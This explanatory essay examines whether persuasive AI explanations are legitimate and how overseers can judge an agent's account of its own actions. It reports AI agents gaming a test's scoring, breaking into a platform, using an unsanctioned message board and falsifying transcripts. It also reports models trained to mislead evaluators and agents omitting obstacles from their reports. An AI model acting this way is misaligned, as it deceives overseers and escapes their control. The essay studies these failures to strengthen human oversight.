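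The links can also be incomplete. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail's claim-finding method on two existing collections of scientific text, it recovered 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other. PaperTrail would not flag an error in a claim it missed.

### Leaving the explanation out

A designer could leave out an explanation that persuades people without helping them check the answer, which would also save reading time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, people without explanations were more reluctant to accept answers but no better at judging them.

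The case for leaving explanations out is stronger for the visual puzzles. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

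On the LSAT questions and the large mazes, however, leaving out the explanation would have taken away something that helped people catch errors.

A designer could also use the AI's confidence to decide when a person's judgment is needed, much as Bansal and colleagues used it to decide how many answers their adaptive explanations would argue for. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the puzzles if the AI's answer had stood whenever its most likely option was far ahead of the second, and the participant's answer had stood otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the participants' actual 60.5%, but the rule was not tested with new people. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability, so this kind of rule would have let many of them stand.

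## Whether openly stated reasons are a legitimate influence

Whether an AI explains its recommendation affects what people decide, so designers have to ask which kinds of influence are acceptable as well as which improve accuracy. A common view is that influence is acceptable when it is open. Giving reasons seems to be the clearest case, because people can see the reasons, think them over and reject them. Telling a buyer that a car has low mileage is open in this way, while spraying the seats with new-car scent is not.

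The view that openly stated reasons are a legitimate influence is harder to apply to AI explanations. Users can read a full explanation and still accept more wrong answers because of it. Whether this influence is legitimate depends partly on what counts as manipulation and partly on how much the explanation leaves out.

### Manipulation with and without hiding

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Roughly, persuasion offers people reasons, coercion takes away their acceptable options, and manipulation influences them without their noticing. Its examples include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions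 by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the damage to autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions, the deeper harm.

On this account, a persuasive AI explanation is manipulative only if something about its influence is hidden and that influence exploits a weakness. Text that users can read may still meet both conditions. Suppose a company knows that people check an answer less after reading a fluent paragraph, and adds fluent paragraphs for that reason without telling anyone. Users see the words but not how the company expects the words to affect them. If the company instead believes that the paragraphs help users find errors, they are harder to call manipulation, because the company isn't targeting a weakness.

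Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. Someone may sulk until a friend gives in, even though the friend knows exactly what is going on. Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defends an "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative if the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons. People who share fake news, for example, often pick stories to show which group they belong to rather than to tell anyone something true. Klenk used to call this indifference "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan every step.

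The same explanation can be manipulative on one account and not on the other. Suppose a company tests ten versions of an explanation, each giving only true and relevant reasons, and keeps the one that leads the most users to accept the AI's answers. On the indifference view this is manipulative, because the company chose the text for its effect on acceptance. Keeping the version that best helps users tell right answers from wrong ones would not be. If the company announced that it had picked the wording people accept most often, the influence would no longer be hidden, so it would not be manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, but it would still be manipulation on the indifference view.

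Li and Yin did something close to this kind of selection when they adjusted explanations to steer people toward the decision most likely to be right. This raised accuracy on most tasks, but that doesn't settle whether the method was acceptable. A product that did the same would still be manipulative on the indifference view, and its users would not know how it was steering them.

A system can also end up favoring persuasive text without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their responses, so if raters prefer convincing explanations, training will favor them. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, a post on the same Cardiff University blog as Klenk's, warns that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation by people who mean no harm. The indifference view covers such cases more easily than a definition based on exploitation, which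 seems to require an exploiter.

### Reasons, process and aim

"Open" is also ambiguous. An explanation could disclose the reasons for an answer, the process that produced it, or the aim of winning agreement. In the invented example below, a bank's AI recommends that a loan officer reject an application.

| What the loan officer could learn | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | The applicant's debts are high compared with their income. |
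| Process that produced the answer | The model relied mainly on the applicant's postal code, and a second model added the sentence about debts afterwards. |
| Aim of winning agreement | The company that sells the system tested several wordings and kept the one that loan officers followed most often. |

The officer sees only the sentence about debts, which may be true and may even be a good reason to refuse the loan. But an officer who knew about the postal code would want to check for discrimination, and one who knew about the tests might read the sentence more skeptically.

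A faithful explanation would show the role of the postal code, but it could still leave out the tests. The aim of winning agreement comes from the choices of the people who designed or trained the system, so even a complete and accurate record of how the model reached this answer might not show that aim.

Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues faced a similar gap. They could see ChatGPT's reasons for an answer but not how those reasons came about, because they did not learn that it had also defended the opposite answer.

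Wanting agreement is not objectionable in itself. A doctor who recommends a vaccine wants the patient to agree, but would not recommend it without believing that it helps. A lawyer would argue for the client whether or not the client was right, but the judge knows this and also hears the other side. An explanation becomes a problem when readers trust it as they would the doctor's advice, although, like the lawyer's argument, it would have been given whether or not the recommendation was correct.

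### How much a convincing explanation proves

The doctor and the lawyer differ in the ratio from the earlier odds formula. A convincing explanation supports an answer only if this ratio is above 1, meaning the explanation is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. If convincing explanations accompany 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a reader who finds an explanation convincing should still be 80% confident in the answer. If they accompany 90% of right answers but only 45% of wrong ones, they are twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and the reader should be about 89% confident.

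An unconvincing explanation can be informative too. With the second AI, unconvincing explanations accompany 10% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so the probability that an answer with an unconvincing explanation is right falls to about 42%. The table also shows how often a reader would decide correctly on two-option questions by accepting every answer, or only those with convincing explanations.

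| | Convincing for 90% of right and 90% of wrong answers | Convincing for 90% of right and 45% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is right, after a convincing explanation | 80% | 89% |
| Probability that the answer is right, after an unconvincing explanation | 80% | 42% |
| Accuracy from accepting every answer | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy from accepting only answers with convincing explanations | 74% | 83% |

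Readers who go by the first AI's explanations do worse than readers who ignore them, because they reject right answers as often as wrong ones. Readers who go by the second AI's explanations gain three points, all from the unconvincing ones. A reader with nothing else to go on would already accept an answer that is 80% likely to be right, so a convincing explanation that raises the likelihood to 89% doesn't change the decision. If a designer made all of the second AI's explanations sound convincing, the gain would therefore disappear.

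Explanations also should not raise the average confidence of users who already know how accurate an AI is. The second AI's explanations are convincing 81% of the time, when the reader should be 89% confident, and unconvincing 19% of the time, when the reader should be 42% confident. The average is still 80%. If these users become more confident overall once the AI explains its answers, they are giving the explanations too much weight, much as people did with the longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

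The rates in the table are invented, and real ones will differ between AI systems, subjects and readers. The ratings in the experiment by Kim and colleagues come close to the first column, but only for unusually misleading questions. A user can get a rough idea of the ratio by asking a chatbot to defend the opposite answer, but the ratio itself depends on how the AI explains the answers it actually gives. A model that can defend anything on request might still explain itself less convincingly when it is wrong.

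### Relying on an AI that is usually right

One might reply that raising acceptance does no harm if the AI is usually right. Someone who is right 60% of the time on their own would do better to follow every recommendation of an AI that is right 80% of the time, unless they can tell which recommendations are wrong. People rely on doctors and weather forecasts in much the same way.

This is a good defense of the person who accepts the advice, but a weaker defense of the explanation. The reason to accept the advice is that the AI is right 80% of the time, and a designer could just tell people that. A persuasive explanation makes each answer seem better supported than it is, and it might raise acceptance just as much for an AI that is right 40% of the time.

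However, stating the AI's accuracy may not work as well. If people ignore the figure but follow a persuasive paragraph, the designer has to choose between more correct decisions and decisions that people make for reasons they understand. In an emergency room, the correct decisions may well matter more. But persuasion is justified only while the AI is better than its users on the cases they face, and people who accept its answers because the explanations sound good will have trouble noticing when it no longer is.

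### Judging an argument by its content

It might also seem unfair to discount an argument because of its source. Who wrote a proof does not affect whether it is valid, and philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. On this view, if an AI gives good reasons, it should not matter that a company wanted people to find them convincing.

This is right for readers who can check the reasons. Suppose an expert finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing but only 5% of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the expert's confidence from 80% to about 99%. A beginner who finds 90% of both kinds convincing should stay at 80%. The ratio of these two rates depends on the reader as much as on the AI, so a company can't show that its explanations are informative by testing them only on experts. Almost anyone can check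 some explanations, such as a highlighted route through a maze.

Even an expert can judge only the reasons given. In the loan example, the sentence about debts could be true and relevant but leave out that a relative has agreed to repay the loan if the applicant can't, and the officer couldn't tell from the sentence that anything was missing. The officer has to rely on whoever selected the reasons to include the important ones, so it matters whether they were trying to inform the officer or to win agreement. Asking about the source is therefore a way to estimate what has been left out, not a fallacy.

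### Withholding reasons

A recommendation without an explanation can also sway people, as the experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues suggests, and it gives them no reasons to examine. Designers therefore can't avoid influencing people by leaving the explanation out.

The case for giving reasons is even stronger for the people a decision affects. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why an algorithm made a decision about credit, insurance or a job can't challenge it when it is unfair or mistaken. A rejected loan applicant may know that the bank has the wrong figure for their debts, but can only point this out after learning that the debts mattered.

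Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it was made, not just a plausible reason for it. If the model relied on the postal code but the bank's letter cites debts, the applicant may spend weeks correcting the debt figure without changing the outcome. This objection therefore supports disclosing more, but it doesn't justify giving a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

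The European Union's AI Act, whose current text the European Commission publishes, treats explanation as a safeguard. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, and to state the expected accuracy. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in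 regulated products such as medical devices. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed to the same dates, so it is unclear how the right in Article 86 works until then. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) lists only one as published, on quality management. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on suppliers and does not do enough about design and context as causes of the bias. None of the three articles expressly requires a company to disclose that it chose the wording of an explanation to win agreement.

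## Judging an AI's account of its own behavior

An AI agent that carries out long tasks, such as repairing software or managing files, may do things nobody asked for. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, a monitoring program flags the deletion, and the agent reports that the folder held only temporary files. An overseer must then clear the action or investigate it.

Clearing an action because of such an account is much like accepting a recommendation because of its explanation, except that the overseer is now judging the AI's own conduct. A dermatologist can look at the mole that a program has classified, but an overseer usually has less information about an agent's conduct than the agent does. The agent may still be wrong about why it acted, since even reasoning traces can be unfaithful. Its developers may also have trained it on human approval, which rewards accounts that people find satisfying.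 The two mistakes an overseer can make are rarely equally serious. Investigating a harmless deletion wastes some of the overseer's time, while clearing a harmful one could lose a company's records.

### When higher accuracy does more harm

In an invented example, an overseer reviews 100 flagged actions, 80 harmless and 20 harmful. Reading the AI's accounts raises the share of harmless actions the overseer clears from 80% to 90%, and the share of harmful ones from 40% to 55%. In the last row of the table, clearing one harmful action counts as much as ten false alarms.

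| | Without accounts | With accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions cleared | 64 | 72 |
| Harmless actions investigated (false alarms) | 16 | 8 |
| Harmful actions cleared | 8 | 11 |
| Harmful actions investigated | 12 | 9 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 81 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 96 | 118 |

The accounts prevent eight false alarms but lead the overseer to clear three more harmful actions. Correct decisions rise from 76 to 81, but accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. At the weight assumed here for a missed harm, the accounts do net harm, and they are worth having only if a missed harm is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

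The answer also depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 2 of the 100 actions were harmful, the same clearance rates would prevent almost ten false alarms and add 0.3 missed harms on average. The accounts would then be worthwhile unless a missed harm were more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. That trade-off may be acceptable for routine office work, but probably not for an agent with access to medical records.

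In the original example, discrimination (*d*′) hardly changes, rising from 1.09 to 1.16, while the criterion (*c*) falls from −0.29 to −0.70. The harm therefore comes from the overseer's greater readiness to clear actions. If an overseer read the accounts but still cleared only 40% of harmful actions, the higher *d*′ would let them clear about 82% of harmless ones, so the accounts would help slightly. But people may not notice that an account has made them more lenient, so they may not know to correct for it.

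### A lone adviser or a debate

The closest experiments come from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a consultancy, researchers assign one adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the adviser argues for it and responds to a judge's questions. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. An overseer who has only the AI's own account is in a similar position.

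Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared the two arrangements with 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge answered a two-option question about a science fiction story they had not read. The advisers had the story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which a single person advised the judge (*p* = 0.04). When that adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

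When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges chose the right answer more often if it argued for the wrong one (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough to give itself away, while judges could never quite rule out that an honest adviser was hiding something. Overseers can't count on newer models to lie as clumsily.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question but made the AI advisers more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. The table compares the results of the two studies.

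| Study and advisers | Judges | Accuracy, lone adviser | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people again did badly when the lone adviser was wrong. In 74% of their mistaken verdicts after consulting a lone adviser, they had failed to draw out the evidence that would have shown the adviser was wrong. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the adviser has left it out, and an overseer reading an agent's account has the same problem.

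In tests with AI judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive lone advisers made the judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Persuasiveness seems to have helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. This may depend on the verified passages, because without them a dishonest debater could have invented a different story.

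### Advisers that are usually right

A consultancy is an artificially hard test because the AI adviser is wrong half the time, and few people would keep using such an adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also let the adviser choose which answer to defend as correct to the judges, which were weaker or equally capable AI models. The adviser chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task.

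These judges found the lone adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When a second AI argued against the chosen answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. In the flagged-actions example, where missing one harm is as bad as ten false alarms, that could be an improvement even if accuracy did not rise. Debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judges answer alone, except where the debaters had a text that the judges lacked.

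Reading an argument for the opposing answer helped people mainly when the AI was wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually right, and it was right on three of their four questions. Half first read an AI-written argument for each answer.

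The people who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who had read them were more accurate when the AI was wrong (*p* < 0.001 in an unplanned analysis). Talking to the chatbot multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about three if they had read both arguments and by about five if they had not. This reduction in the chatbot's influence did not differ clearly between right and wrong answers, so the arguments may mostly have made people more cautious.

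The chatbot's inconsistencies also helped people reach the right answer. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the chatbot's first answer was wrong but the person answered correctly afterward. In 40 of them, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, combined several of its replies to reach the right answer, or both. In another 20, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation.

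### Judges with mistaken beliefs

An overseer may start with an opinion, such as that the system is reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, then saw advice from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

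Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while accuracy after a consultancy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest, because the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, judging from the percentages. That is too few to establish a nine-point difference between the final scores. Accuracy after a debate was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

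Results with AI judges were mixed, which matters because companies also use AI models to monitor agents. A debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both judges were already right about 85% of the time without a debate, so there were far more right answers that a debate could change than wrong ones it could fix.

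Debate also did better than consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. But this advantage may not last as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the best of four ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one, but all four worked less well as the stronger AI improved.

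### Training that makes errors more convincing

The advisers in these experiments were persuasive because researchers had told them to argue for an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, can make it similarly persuasive without such an instruction if people approve of wrong answers that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long texts and argued for its answers. The researchers used two different rewards for this model, one from a program that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one from a program that had learned general preferences from chatbot users. The other model wrote programs and earned a reward if its program passed two simple tests, much like those that evaluators wrote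 in a pilot study.

New evaluators then judged the model's answers from before and after training. They had the text and three minutes for each reading question, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
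| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' overall approval by 6 to 14 points but hardly improved the answers. If evaluators cleared 65% of harmful actions instead of 40%, they would miss five more of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both the untrained and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. But the trained model chose or invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's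 program passed 58%, but it typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, and those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The models were small, and they produced answers and programs rather than accounts of their own conduct. Still, developers who reward agents for reports that people like create the same incentive to mislead.

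Later work has used debate during training, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers intended) compared with a standard method based on AI feedback.

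### Agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators then had to judge AI conduct on a large scale. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results.

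METR concluded, partly from the agents' recorded reasoning, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators could compare that reasoning with the agents' messages and actions. The order of events supports the conclusion, because agents seeking only the answers would have had little reason to continue after the first four hours.

The records were not fully reliable, since 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report. METR also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigators therefore couldn't change the test and see whether that model behaved differently, which would have checked its motives more directly.

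The investigators had too much text to read in full, so they relied heavily on other OpenAI models to analyze it. One of these models had also played a minor part in the incident. METR reported that in one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. METR found no evidence that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose, but someone who read only their summaries would have judged the agent less harshly than the transcript warranted.

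### Obstacles missing from a report

An account can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

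Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the file for May is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning May. The arithmetic may be correct and every sentence about the eleven files true, but the user will assume the figure covers the whole year. Reading the report more carefully won't help, because nothing in it looks wrong. Even when the text reveals a gap, people often miss it, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

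The omission can cause harm even if it isn't deliberate. A model may leave out an obstacle because people have preferred reports of finished work, or because it has lost track of the problem during a long task. In either case, the remedy is to compare the report with a record of what the agent did. Such records often exist. For example, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it listed universal monitoring of the model's full activity, including its reasoning, among its internal security measures.

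### Rules for overseers

None of the experiments described here had people judge a frontier model's account of its own actions. Any rules for overseers therefore depend on results from related tasks and may fail in practice for reasons those tasks did not reveal.

An overseer should read the record of what the agent did, and write down a provisional judgment, before reading the agent's account. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice in the experiment with meals. The written judgment also makes it possible to see afterwards which decisions the account changed. Khan and colleagues found some support for putting evidence first. Their AI judges were more accurate when they saw only verified passages than when the same kind of passages came with arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest side.

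The rule is hard to follow when the record is very long. An overseer can have another AI summarize it, but the summary is one more account to judge. As a compromise, people can read a random sample of records in full and compare them with the summaries. That would show how often the summaries are misleading, though a small sample could easily miss a rare and serious act. Overseers also need to keep the records where agents can't alter them.

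When overseers read an agent's account, they should look for claims they can check. "The folder contained 40 files, all created by the test program" is such a claim, while "I acted carefully" is not. To deal with omissions, they can require the agent to state whether each step succeeded, failed or did not take place. An agent that skipped a missing sales file would then have to report the gap or make a false statement that the record could contradict.

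But claims that pass a check can still mislead. Dishonest advisers in the consultancies showed judges genuine passages and withheld the ones that mattered. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The programs that Wen and colleagues studied passed the tests that evaluators had thought of. Overseers should therefore choose some checks themselves, and vary them, rather than checking only what the account mentions.

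For serious cases, a second AI can argue that the action was harmful. It needs the full record, because an opponent that sees only the account can't point out what is missing. It should preferably be a different model, since a copy may miss the same things as the first or describe the first one's conduct too kindly, as in the Hugging Face investigation. An opponent that always argues for harm will also make some harmless actions look suspicious. That is acceptable when missing a harmful action would do serious damage, but the false alarms could overwhelm a team that reviews thousands of minor actions a day.

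If several people review the same case, they should probably vote separately. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on each debate question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, letting people discuss a debate after reading it barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

Finally, an organization can test its reviewers by mixing in cases where it already knows what the agent did. Some cases should come with true accounts, some with false or incomplete ones, and some with no account. The results give the two clearance rates with and without accounts, and the organization can use these figures to repeat the cost calculation from the flagged-actions example.

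Such tests need many harmful cases. An organization would need about 170 judgments of harmful cases with the AI's account and another 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of harmful actions that reviewers clear. Reviewers may also be more suspicious if they know that some accounts are false, or if the test contains far more harmful actions than they usually see.

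The false accounts must also resemble those that real systems produce. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deception. The method had detected deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on errors that had become convincing through ordinary training. Human reviewers might likewise catch false accounts written for the test but miss those a model learned to produce in training. Past incidents are a better source of test cases, as long as investigators established what happened without relying on the agent's own account.
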